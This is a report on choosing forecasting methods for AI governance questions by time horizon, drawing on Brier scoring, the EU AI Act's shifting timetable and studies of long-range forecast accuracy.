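# Matching Foresight Methods to the Time Horizon of AI Governance Questions

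## Four ways of forecasting and how they are scored

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most governance decisions depend on expectations about the future, such as how capable AI systems will become, how quickly firms will adopt them and what legislatures will do. Policy makers get these expectations mainly from Delphi panels, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and scenarios. These four methods give different kinds of answers, and which kind is useful depends a good deal on how far ahead policy makers need to look.

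One example question, asked in January 2026, is whether the United States will have a federal law that restricts large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

With a deadline at the end of 2026, the question is fairly concrete. Any bill that could pass in time probably exists in draft, and Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, runs a contract on almost exactly this question. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law counts if it bans the creation of AI products, limits how developers train them (for instance, by capping parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), bars certain uses, or restricts trade in them with foreign customers and suppliers. Such rules can determine whether a new law settles a contract. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images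 of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A contract on the same question for 2025, which the brokerage Robinhood listed as *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, kept trading afterwards at one cent because the Act had not settled it.

If the deadline moves to the end of 2028, a congressional election falls in between, and perhaps nobody has yet written the bill that will matter. A forecaster can still project existing measurements forward, such as how fast models improve and how much companies spend on them, and then judge how Congress would react.

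By the end of 2040, the question may no longer measure whether Congress has regulated AI. Kalshi's rules depend on large language models and parameter counts, and developers may by then build AI in some other way. Congress could then regulate AI heavily and the correct answer would still be "no". An official designing an agency today learns little from a probability on that question, and more from thinking through several different futures in which the agency might have to work.

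The time between making a forecast and learning the answer is the question's *time horizon*. (METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which this report calls the *task time horizon*.) A question is in the *near range* if its time horizon is under one year, the *middle range* if it is one to three years, the *far range* if it is three to ten, and the *remote range* if it is more than ten. The three deadlines above fall in the near range, at the outer edge of the middle range, and in the remote range. Older guides use coarser divisions. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) counts anything within five years as short term, five to ten years as medium term and the rest as long term. It adds that the right time frame varies with the technology, since decisions about software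 may move much faster than decisions about agricultural genetics. AI questions need finer divisions close to the present.

### What goes in and what comes out

A *Delphi* is a survey of experts in repeated anonymous rounds. Each expert answers a questionnaire with an estimate, such as the year by which AI will be able to do a certain job, and gives reasons. The organisers send the panel a summary of the answers without names and invite everyone to revise. They stop after a set number of rounds, or when the answers agree or stop changing. The result is usually a median and a spread around it, often a range of dates. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation invented the method in the 1950s for a military problem, according to the OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method*. They wanted to use a group's knowledge without one forceful member swaying the rest or everyone drifting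 into agreement, as can happen in a committee. The method can still push experts towards consensus. The National Research Council notes that some researchers think the search for a group view suppresses valuable information, so the spread and the reasons matter as well as the median.

A *prediction market* is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Traders buy and sell based on what they know, and the resulting price can be read as a probability. Kalshi's AI legislation contract pays $1.00, so when Solflare's page showed it at 32 percent, the market was in effect valuing the contract at about 32 cents. This reading assumes that traders are neutral about risk, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, think is reasonable when the sums are small. They also describe contracts that pay in proportion to a number, such as a candidate's share of the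 vote, whose price gives the expected value of that number. A series of yes-or-no contracts with successive deadlines would give something close to a full distribution of dates. Modern prediction markets began with elections. After polls failed to predict Jesse Jackson's win in Michigan's 1988 Democratic primary, economists in Iowa set up a market to see whether it could serve as an alternative to polling, according to the University of Iowa's *Iowa Electronic Markets lets traders sell futures on election candidates* (2016).

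*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data, such as the computing power that developers use to train leading models, and extending it to estimate future values. Technology forecasters adopted it to predict capability, with Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips as the standard example. Others developed S-shaped curves to predict when a product would mature and a newer one would replace it. Every version relies on the assumption that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. The curve alone gives no probabilities, so the forecaster has to add a band of uncertainty to answer a question like "how likely is it that a model will pass this threshold by 2028?"

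A *scenario* is a detailed description of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, and is usually one of a set. Herman Kahn developed scenarios as a formal method at RAND early in the Cold War to think through nuclear deterrence, where planners had no past cases to count. He often started from a future without surprises and then worked out how surprises might change it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a recent example of the method. The researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the path of AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of the most powerful models. The nine factors allow 512 combinations. The team threw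 out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of story.

### Tournaments and surveys

Two other formats are very common in AI forecasting, and people sometimes mistake them for Delphi panels. A *forecasting tournament* gives many people the same questions, collects their probabilities and scores everyone once the answers are known. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes one that the mathematics department at the University of York runs for football's World Cup and European Championship, in which every entrant submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. Tournaments on world affairs work the same way. *Superforecasters* are people selected for their accuracy in such tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so.

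In a *single-round expert survey* each respondent answers once, and the researchers report the distribution of answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out a programme of monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public, with topics that change from wave to wave. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* presents a wave on AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of very large computing facilities.

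A Delphi differs from both a tournament and a survey. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) gives the method three features: members of the group do not learn who gave which opinion, the organisers feed the opinions from each round into the next, and a statistic expresses the group's view. A tournament needs none of these, because its purpose is to find out who forecasts well. A survey may well have the anonymity and the statistic, but it lacks the feedback, even when it is repeated. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that panelists had, for the first time, updated an answer from the previous summer, which shows how opinion moved over a year of news. A Delphi's second round shows how opinion moves when experts learn what their colleagues think and why, and it can move in a different direction.

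### The Brier score

Probabilities from any of these sources can go through the same test. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means that the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities to four events in the coming year: a regulator publishes its guidance (90 percent), a bill passes (70 percent), a court strikes down a rule (20 percent) and two countries sign a treaty (10 percent). Only the guidance is published. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their average, 0.55 ÷ 4, or about 0.14. Nearly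 all of it comes from the bill. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25, whatever happened.

Squaring the difference means that analysts minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an analyst believes that a bill has a 70 percent chance of passing. If the penalty were the plain difference, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70 percent and 0.30 for stating 100 percent, so the analyst would do better to exaggerate. With squared differences, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 percent and 0.30 for stating 100 percent. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, and Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives it as the reason for squaring. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) raises the same concern, remarking that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but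 himself" if he hopes to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones.

Brier scores are reported on two scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. Brier used the second because he added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a forecaster gives snow a 75 percent chance on one day and 92 percent on another, and it snows both days. The forecaster's score is 0.034 on the scale from 0 to 1 and 0.069 on Brier's. Comparing scores from two publications therefore requires checking which scale each one uses. Every Brier score given below is on the scale from 0 to 1.

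### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular question.

In a hypothetical set of 200 policy questions, 60 turn out "yes". Ann gives every question a 30 percent chance of "yes". Ben gives 90 percent to 50 questions, 45 of which turn out "yes", and 10 percent to the other 150, 15 of which do. Cho splits the questions into the same two groups but is less confident, giving 60 percent to the 50 and 40 percent to the 150.

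| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Tells likely events from unlikely ones? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% on all 200 | Perfectly | No | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 50, 10% on 150 | Perfectly | Yes | 0.09 |
| Cho | 60% on 50, 40% on 150 | No | Yes | 0.18 |

Suppose a ministry has the staff to prepare for 50 of the 200 events. Ann's forecasts give it no reason to prefer one event to another, and if it picks at random, it will on average prepare for 15 events that happen. If it uses Ben's or Cho's forecasts, it will prepare for 45. Ann's forecasts lack *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and no adjustment can add it. Cho's forecasts have discrimination but lack calibration, which is much easier to fix. Once a record exists, an analyst can read Cho's 60% as 90% and Cho's 40% as 10%.

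The Brier score mixes the two qualities, but it can be split into parts. In Kolassa's example, a forecaster makes 64 forecasts, 30 of the events happen, and the score is 0.199. Difficulty contributes 0.249, the score anyone would get by forecasting the overall frequency for every event. Miscalibration adds 0.012 (for example, two of the eight events to which the forecaster gave no chance happened). Successful sorting subtracts 0.061. Statisticians call this last part "resolution", but from here on this report uses the word only as forecasting platforms do, for the point at which a question's answer is settled under rules fixed in advance.

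A score is hard to interpret on its own because some questions are easier than others. If only one event in fifty happens, a person who says 2 percent every time scores 0.02, which looks very good but requires no insight. A forecaster therefore needs a *baseline* to beat, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "the usual frequency". Meteorologists measure the improvement with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Against Ann's constant 30 percent, Ben's skill score is 0.57 and Cho's is 0.14. Zero means no improvement, and a negative number means the baseline did better. The guide *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores are unstable on small sets of questions and that rare events need larger samples. The need for larger samples matters for AI governance because many of the events that worry policy makers are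 rare.

The choice of baseline can make a forecaster look better or worse. In Brier's example it rained on three days out of ten. A constant forecast of 30 percent scores 0.21, but nobody knew that frequency beforehand. A forecaster who relied on a long-run frequency of 20 percent would have scored 0.22. That gap is small, but it could be large for AI legislation, where there are few past years to count and the rate may be changing.

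A method has *demonstrated validity* for a question when its scored forecasts on similar questions, at the same time horizon, have beaten a simple baseline. Good forecasts of next month's votes in Congress do not demonstrate a method's validity for questions about treaties in 2040.

### Why scenarios need a different test

A scenario has no probability attached, so the formula cannot score it. Checking whether any scenario in a set came true would also prove little, because the writers never claimed that any of them was likely, and with enough scenarios one will fit. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive". It left out futures in which powerful models circulate freely without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policy. A set chosen this way is not even a rough estimate of what will happen.

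Adding probabilities would turn the scenarios into forecasts, but they would be hard to score. The more detail a story contains, the less likely it is to happen exactly as told. If all 512 combinations of the nine factors were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and a forecaster could earn an excellent Brier score by giving every one a probability near zero. A scenario can also look wrong because it was useful, for example if a story about misuse leads a government to add safeguards and the misuse never happens.

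Researchers could test whether scenarios improve judgement or decisions, a familiar idea in forecasting generally. The guide *Forecast verification* separates a forecast's quality, or how well it matches events, from its value, or how much it helps someone to decide. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. The National Research Council similarly considers a technology forecast successful if the decisions that follow turn out better than they would have without it.

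An experiment on scenarios might randomly assign officials either to work through a set of them or to read an ordinary briefing of the same length. Both groups would then give probabilities for questions that resolve within a year, and the researchers would compare their Brier scores. This would measure judgement only over the near term, while scenarios are mostly meant for longer horizons. To test decisions, each group could draft a plan, and assessors who did not know which group had written it could judge how well it would hold up in futures that appeared in neither the scenarios nor the briefing. Their marks would be opinions, and nobody would learn for years whether the plan with the higher mark was better.

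## Working out how far ahead an AI policy question looks

Policy questions often sound more immediate than they are. Suppose a labour minister asks in December 2026 whether employers should have to audit the AI tools they use in hiring. The minister wants advice within weeks. But the audits would begin only after parliament had passed a law and firms had had time to prepare, and the law might then stand unchanged for years. The advice has to suit the hiring tools of that later period. An analyst can find out how far off the period is by writing down four dates:

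1. The *decision date*, when policy makers settle the content of the rule.
2. The *effect date*, when people first have to follow it. The time from the decision date to the effect date is the rule's *lead time*.
3. The *observation date*, when data on the results first become available.
4. The *revision date*, when policy makers will next have a real chance to change the rule.

Suppose parliament passes the law in June 2027, audits start in January 2029, the ministry publishes the first year's results in mid-2030, and a review falls due in January 2032. The rule would operate unchanged from January 2029 to January 2032, so forecasts made in December 2026 have to cover a period from about two to five years ahead. The minister's question for this month therefore runs from the middle range into the far range.

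The observation date shows whether the reviewers will have results to work from. If the review fell in January 2030, before the ministry had any results, the reviewers would know little more than the drafters did. They would probably leave the rule unchanged, so the forecast would have to extend to the next review.

Some questions are as near-term as they sound. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI. One amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the ban applies from 2 December 2026, and the European Commission must check the Act's list of banned practices once a year. The legislators had to look about five months ahead to the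 start of the ban and about a year ahead to the first check, and the apps they wanted to stop were already in wide use.

### The four dates for the EU AI Act

Most of the Act looks much further ahead. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. The proposal banned a few practices and placed most of its obligations on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI used as a safety component in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. The second is stand-alone AI for uses listed in Annex III. Providers of both have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

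The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the accompanying draft law set out the original timetable. The draft would have applied 24 months after entering into force, though its budget statement put full application a year and a half after adoption. The Commission would have reported on how the law was working three years after it began to apply. If Parliament and the Council had agreed within two years, the rules would have begun to apply in spring 2025 and the first review would have come in 2028. So even on a quick timetable, the drafters were writing for a period four to seven years away.

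Negotiations on the EU AI Act took more than three years. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions take effect on staggered dates. *Article 113*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the original dates, two of which the Omnibus moved in 2026. The review dates come from *Article 112* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

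| Part of the Act | Date set in 2024 | Date after the Omnibus | Years after the April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 Feb 2025 | Same | 3.8 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Same | 4.3 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 5.3, now 6.6 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 6.3, now 7.3 |
| First report on the whole Act | 2 Aug 2029 | Same | 8.3 |
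| Final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 Aug 2030 | Same | 9.3 |

In the 2024 version, the rules for Annex III uses would have applied from August 2026 until the review in August 2029, or 5.3 to 8.3 years after the proposal. The postponement moved the start to 6.6 years after the proposal. On every version of the timetable, deciding in April 2021 which uses of AI were dangerous enough to need these rules was a far-range question.

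The European Commission explained that Annex III of the AI Act covered only systems whose risks had already appeared or would probably appear "in the near future". That period would be over by the time the list took effect. The Commission knew the list would become outdated and gave itself the power to add to it, but only within areas the law already named.

The drafters also had to forecast the effect date, which proved difficult. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards that the EU has recognised, so the rules are hard to apply before the standards exist. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's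 timeline. In the Omnibus, the legislators postponed the rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, citing late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The observation date is even later. Under the European Union's amended rules, a type of high-risk system lawfully on the market before the effect date is exempt from most requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. Data from December 2027 onwards will therefore cover both systems that follow the rules and older ones that need not. An analyst who uses the statute's effect date will often be too optimistic, and would do better to give a range of dates that allows for each thing the rule depends on.

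### What changed in AI between the proposal and the effect dates

The 2021 proposal classed a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose, as product safety law does. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but it works badly for a large language model, which the same customer may use to write a poem, summarise a contract and rank job applicants. The proposal had no chapter on the developers of such general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, after these models had become the centre of public attention. They set the new duties to apply from August 2025, a year before the general date, and cited the fast pace of the technology as the reason in a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

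The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grew by a factor of about 90 to 200 between the Act's proposal and its entry into force. The same analysis estimates a further gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

The changes continued after 2024. The European Union's legislators justified the ban on intimate images by pointing to tools that had spread since they adopted the Act. They also listed codes for the organisations that will inspect high-risk systems, and put "Agentic AI" (AI that carries out tasks with some independence) under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

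As in the 2021 proposal, the final Act sorts AI into banned, high-risk and lightly regulated uses, and Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses. But the definition of AI changed. The Commission wanted it to be as "future proof as possible" and attached a list of AI techniques that it would keep up to date. The final Act has no such list, and the annex that held it now contains product safety laws.

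Some of the drafters' choices aged better than others, although all of them faced the same time horizon. It would be unfair to score any of these choices as a failed forecast, since the Commission gave no probabilities and tried to avoid predicting beyond the near future.

### Sorting questions by distance and by kind

These differences arise because questions vary in kind as well as in distance, and four kinds cover most of AI policy. A *dated event*, such as a regulator publishing guidance, may or may not happen by a deadline and resembles past events. A *quantity with a data series* is a number that somebody already measures regularly. A *first-of-its-kind event* has no past cases to count. A question with *unstable terms* has key words that may no longer refer to anything useful when the answer is due.

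The table below sorts fourteen questions by kind and by time horizon, counted from December 2026. Most come from the AI Act, its 2021 proposal or the Omnibus. One comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers to define risk tiers and to estimate when their models will reach the next tier. The others come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on US data centres, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections to 2034, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (which counts software as a product), and the UN advisory body on AI, which in 2024 discussed an international agency for AI but did not recommend one.

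| Range | Question | Taken from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Will the Commission publish guidelines for makers of high-risk products by 1 August 2027? | Omnibus | Dated event |
| Near | Will every EU country have a scheme for testing new AI under supervision by 2 August 2027? | AI Act | Dated event |
| Near | Will a developer release a model in a higher risk tier than any of its earlier ones within a year? | Code of practice | First of its kind |
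| Middle | What share of EU companies will use AI in 2028? | 2021 proposal | Quantity |
| Middle | How much electricity will US data centres use in 2028? | Berkeley Lab | Quantity |
| Middle | Will the Commission recommend new areas for Annex III by 2 August 2028? | AI Act | Dated event |
| Middle | Will the Commission propose an EU agency for AI by 2 August 2029? | AI Act | Dated event |
| Middle | How many models will exceed the Act's threshold for training compute in November 2029? | AI Act | Quantity |
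| Far | Will legislators postpone the August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems? | Omnibus | Dated event |
| Far | Will an EU court award damages against an AI developer under the new liability rules by the end of 2030? | Product Liability Directive | First of its kind |
| Far | Will "general-purpose AI model" still describe the most capable systems at the 2033 review? | AI Act | Unstable terms |
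| Far | How many software developers will the United States employ in 2034? | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quantity |
| Remote | Will Annex III cover the most harmful uses of AI at the 2037 review? | AI Act | Unstable terms |
| Remote | Will an international agency have the power to inspect AI developers by 2040? | UN advisory body | First of its kind |

The kind of question determines what baseline a forecaster can use, and so whether anyone can show that a method works. For a dated event, the baseline is how often similar events happen on time. The two missed standards deadlines are a small sample, but the EU's past deadlines would supply many more cases. The question about an EU agency for AI also counts as a dated event, because the EU has created many agencies. For a quantity, the baseline is that the trend continues. In 2021 there was already a long data series on the growth of training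 compute, so a forecaster could at least have extended the curve. The question of which legal categories AI would need in 2026 had no past trend to extend.

Forecasts of first-of-its-kind events are hard to score even when the events are close. Suppose forecasters are asked every year whether an unprecedented event will happen that year, and it first happens in the tenth year. A forecaster who answers "no" every year gets an average Brier score of 0.10, and one who answers 10 percent every year gets 0.09. Even after ten years, that difference is too small to tell skill from luck. A forecast of whether a riskier model will be released next year can therefore be harder to validate than a forecast of company use of AI two years from now.

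Extrapolating a quantity also requires existing data on it. The European Commission planned in 2021 to judge the AI Act partly by the number of serious incidents, counted every six months. Systematic reporting of incidents depends on the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply, so nobody can extrapolate that number. The Commission's other indicators have better data. Total investment in AI comes from official sources, and the share of companies using AI comes from regular surveys.

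A question can change kind as its time horizon lengthens. The United States has counted software developers for decades, so next year's number is an ordinary quantity. By 2034, AI may do much of the job's current work and people with that title may do something else, which would leave the analyst with a long data series for a term whose meaning has changed. To check for this, the analyst can describe two very different ways AI could develop and ask whether a stranger could settle the question in both. The Kalshi contract on AI legislation passes this test for 2026 and probably fails it for 2040.

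### Collingridge's dilemma and revisable rules

Waiting shortens the time horizon of a policy question but makes the technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to choose well. Once the effects are plain, customers rely on the technology and firms have invested in it, so controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples of early ignorance is a British Royal Commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

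Waiting to act shortens the gap between the decision and the period that matters, but it leaves less that the decision can change. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the AI Act may be premature and may commit institutions to a path that AI development does not follow, and also that the chance to shape the technology is shrinking as companies deploy it.

The usual reply is to write rules that are easy to revise. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could easily correct once they learned more. If policy makers can change a rule every year, its drafters need to forecast only as far as the next change, and a long-range question becomes a series of shorter-range ones. Rules that take effect when a measurement passes a set level work similarly.

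The AI Act has some of this flexibility, and the European Commission describes it as "easy and quick to adapt". The Commission can add uses to Annex III through delegated acts, which are changes it makes itself under powers in the law. It can also change the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Implementation*, 2024). Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. For a new use in an existing area, such as a new kind of hiring software, the time horizon can therefore be as short as a year or two.

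Other parts of the Act are much slower to change. The Centre for Future Generations expects the Act to be difficult to amend, which is a reasonable fear for anything outside the Commission's delegated powers, because changing it takes a new law. Under pressure, the Omnibus took eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have begun to apply. That is quick for EU legislation, but most of the changes concerned dates and procedures. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that they are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

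Revision also shortens the time horizon only if evidence arrives before the revision date, and the postponement leaves less time for that. The legislators moved the dates when the rules take effect but not the review dates. When the Commission reports in August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, it will have at most eight months of experience with the rules for Annex III uses, instead of the 24 months it would have had under the 2024 timetable. The rules for AI in regulated products will start to apply on the day that report is due. For the wider report of August 2029, the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the Annex III rules instead of 36.

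A revision also cannot undo everything that happened in the meantime. The exemption for systems already on the market reflects Collingridge's second problem, since companies have sold these systems and customers rely on them. Some mistakes are even harder to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the model later proves dangerous, no amendment can recall the copies. For harms like this, the drafters still have to look as far ahead as the harm could reach, no matter how often they can change the rule.

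Frequent revision also burdens those who must follow the rules. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system for ten years wants to know which requirements the system will face, and a company that prepared early for August 2026 may regret the expense. EU legislators acknowledged this when they cited legal certainty as a reason for settling the new dates quickly.

An analyst should therefore use the next revision date only where policy makers have the power to make the change and will have data by then. One example is the question of which entirely new areas of AI use the EU should treat as high-risk. The Commission's report is due in August 2028. If a new law then passed as quickly as the Omnibus and gave companies two years to prepare, the rules would take effect in spring 2031. If it took as long to pass as the original Act, they would take effect in late 2033. In December 2026, the question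 therefore has a time horizon of at least four years, and about seven at the slower pace, despite the yearly checks.

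## Checking how a method's accuracy falls with distance

In December 2026, the question of which new areas the AI Act should cover has a time horizon of four to seven years, so an analyst needs a method that works at that distance. People who sell forecasts tend to offer a success story, perhaps that a firm's expert panel predicted in 2018 that AI would boom. The analyst should ask for much more evidence before relying on the same panel for 2031.

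The panel's accuracy can be checked only if it stated an event, a deadline and a probability. "AI will transform office work" would fit almost any outcome, and people can interpret words for probability very differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs landing had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy took it as much more encouraging. Luke Muehlhauser retells the story in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He examined past forecasts for ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and most had no baseline for comparison.

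The analyst also needs the complete set of forecasts. If a firm made 400 forecasts in 2018 and shows clients only the best twelve, the clients can't judge its accuracy from those. Even a complete set can make forecasters look more accurate than they are if they chose the questions, because people tend to pick subjects they know and events that look easy to predict. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only on questions that both of them answered.

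A method's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. If spending on AI had already been rising for years, a forecast that extended the trend would also have predicted the boom.

Showing that a method is more accurate than a baseline can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the method's squared error is on average 0.02 lower than the baseline's, and this lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. The lead reaches twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck, after about 225 questions, since (2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 225.

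That calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which distant ones rarely are. Anyone who made forecasts in 2015 about air travel, school attendance and oil demand in 2020 missed the pandemic on all three. If results on every pair of questions have the same correlation ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine, and the total never passes ten, however many the panel adds. The way out is to gather forecasts from different periods, so that one shock cannot spoil them all. In the far range that takes decades.

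Finally, the scored questions have to resemble the one at hand, as the definition of demonstrated validity requires.

### Up to a year ahead

The Good Judgment Project comes close to meeting these demands. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran it for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and it produced the superforecasters. Most of its forecasts had horizons of only one to six months, but some had longer ones. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows accuracy by the number of days left before a question closed.

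The chart measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not measure calibration. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored roughly 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it. The superforecasters were about as accurate then as they were 125 days before the close. Just before the close, both groups were almost always right.

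Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly beyond a year, though he says nobody can know. The chart's only baseline is chance.

Part of the improvement near the close may come from questions that ask whether an event will happen by a certain date. Suppose an event has a known 5 percent chance of happening each month. Twelve months out, the right forecast is 46 percent, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25, the same as for a guess of 50 percent. If the event has still not happened when one month remains, the right forecast is 5 percent, with an expected score of about 0.05. The score improves because fewer months remain in which the event could happen, even though the forecaster knows no more about any single month than before.

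### Hobby forecasts beyond a year

For longer distances, the largest public records come from two websites for amateur forecasters. PredictionBook lets anyone record a probability or judge an outcome. Metaculus has stricter rules, and its moderators settle the questions. The table covers 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 PredictionBook users.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated | Corrected value of a stated 80% |
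|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 74% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 62% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 58% |

Taken at face value, the forecasts got better with distance. The fourth column may explain this. It gives the Brier score people would expect if their probabilities were right, which falls as those probabilities move away from 50 percent. PredictionBook's users gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions, mostly low ones, probably because they were asking about different things. Questions about next month are often close calls that somebody is worried about, while questions about ten years from now are often about whether something spectacular will happen, and usually it does not.

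In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav separated this effect from the effect of distance. Across all forecasts, the correlation between time to resolution and Brier score was close to zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). But when niplav compared only forecasts on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate on both sites. Comparing each forecast with the average score on its question also makes the distant ones look slightly worse. niplav later warned that the analysis had contained large mistakes and might still contain some, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

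The last column of the table shows a bias towards "yes". The column applies a straight-line correction, fitted to half of the forecasts by people who had made at least 25. A forecast of 80 percent was corrected to about 74 percent within a year and about 58 percent beyond five years. The corrections are rough, and beyond a year they did not make the other half of the forecasts well calibrated. Similarly, Metaculus community forecasts were very well calibrated within a year, but at longer distances events happened less often than the community expected.

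One explanation is that people hesitate to give a plausible-sounding event a probability below 10 percent when it has years in which to happen. This is a danger in AI policy, where many questions are about such events, including treaties, licensing regimes and major disasters.

On PredictionBook, people's experience affected their accuracy more than how far ahead they were forecasting. People who made only one forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245. This was slightly worse than the 0.242 they would have got by always answering 41 percent, the share of the least active users' questions that resolved "yes". People with over 100 forecasts scored 0.153. The two groups did not answer the same questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

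The records also contain less evidence than their size suggests. Seventy-six people made 68 percent of the PredictionBook forecasts, and one of them made 4,301. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports only eight Metaculus questions with a scorable forecast from five years before resolution, which is too few to support any claim about long-range accuracy.

### Old technology forecasts and the judge's discretion

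For longer periods, researchers have mostly checked old reports against what happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter time horizons and when they used quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, rather than qualitative ones.

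Expert forecasts still had the highest share of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. A regulator deciding whether to prepare for a technology at all may want experts, while one choosing when a rule takes effect needs a quantitative forecast as well.

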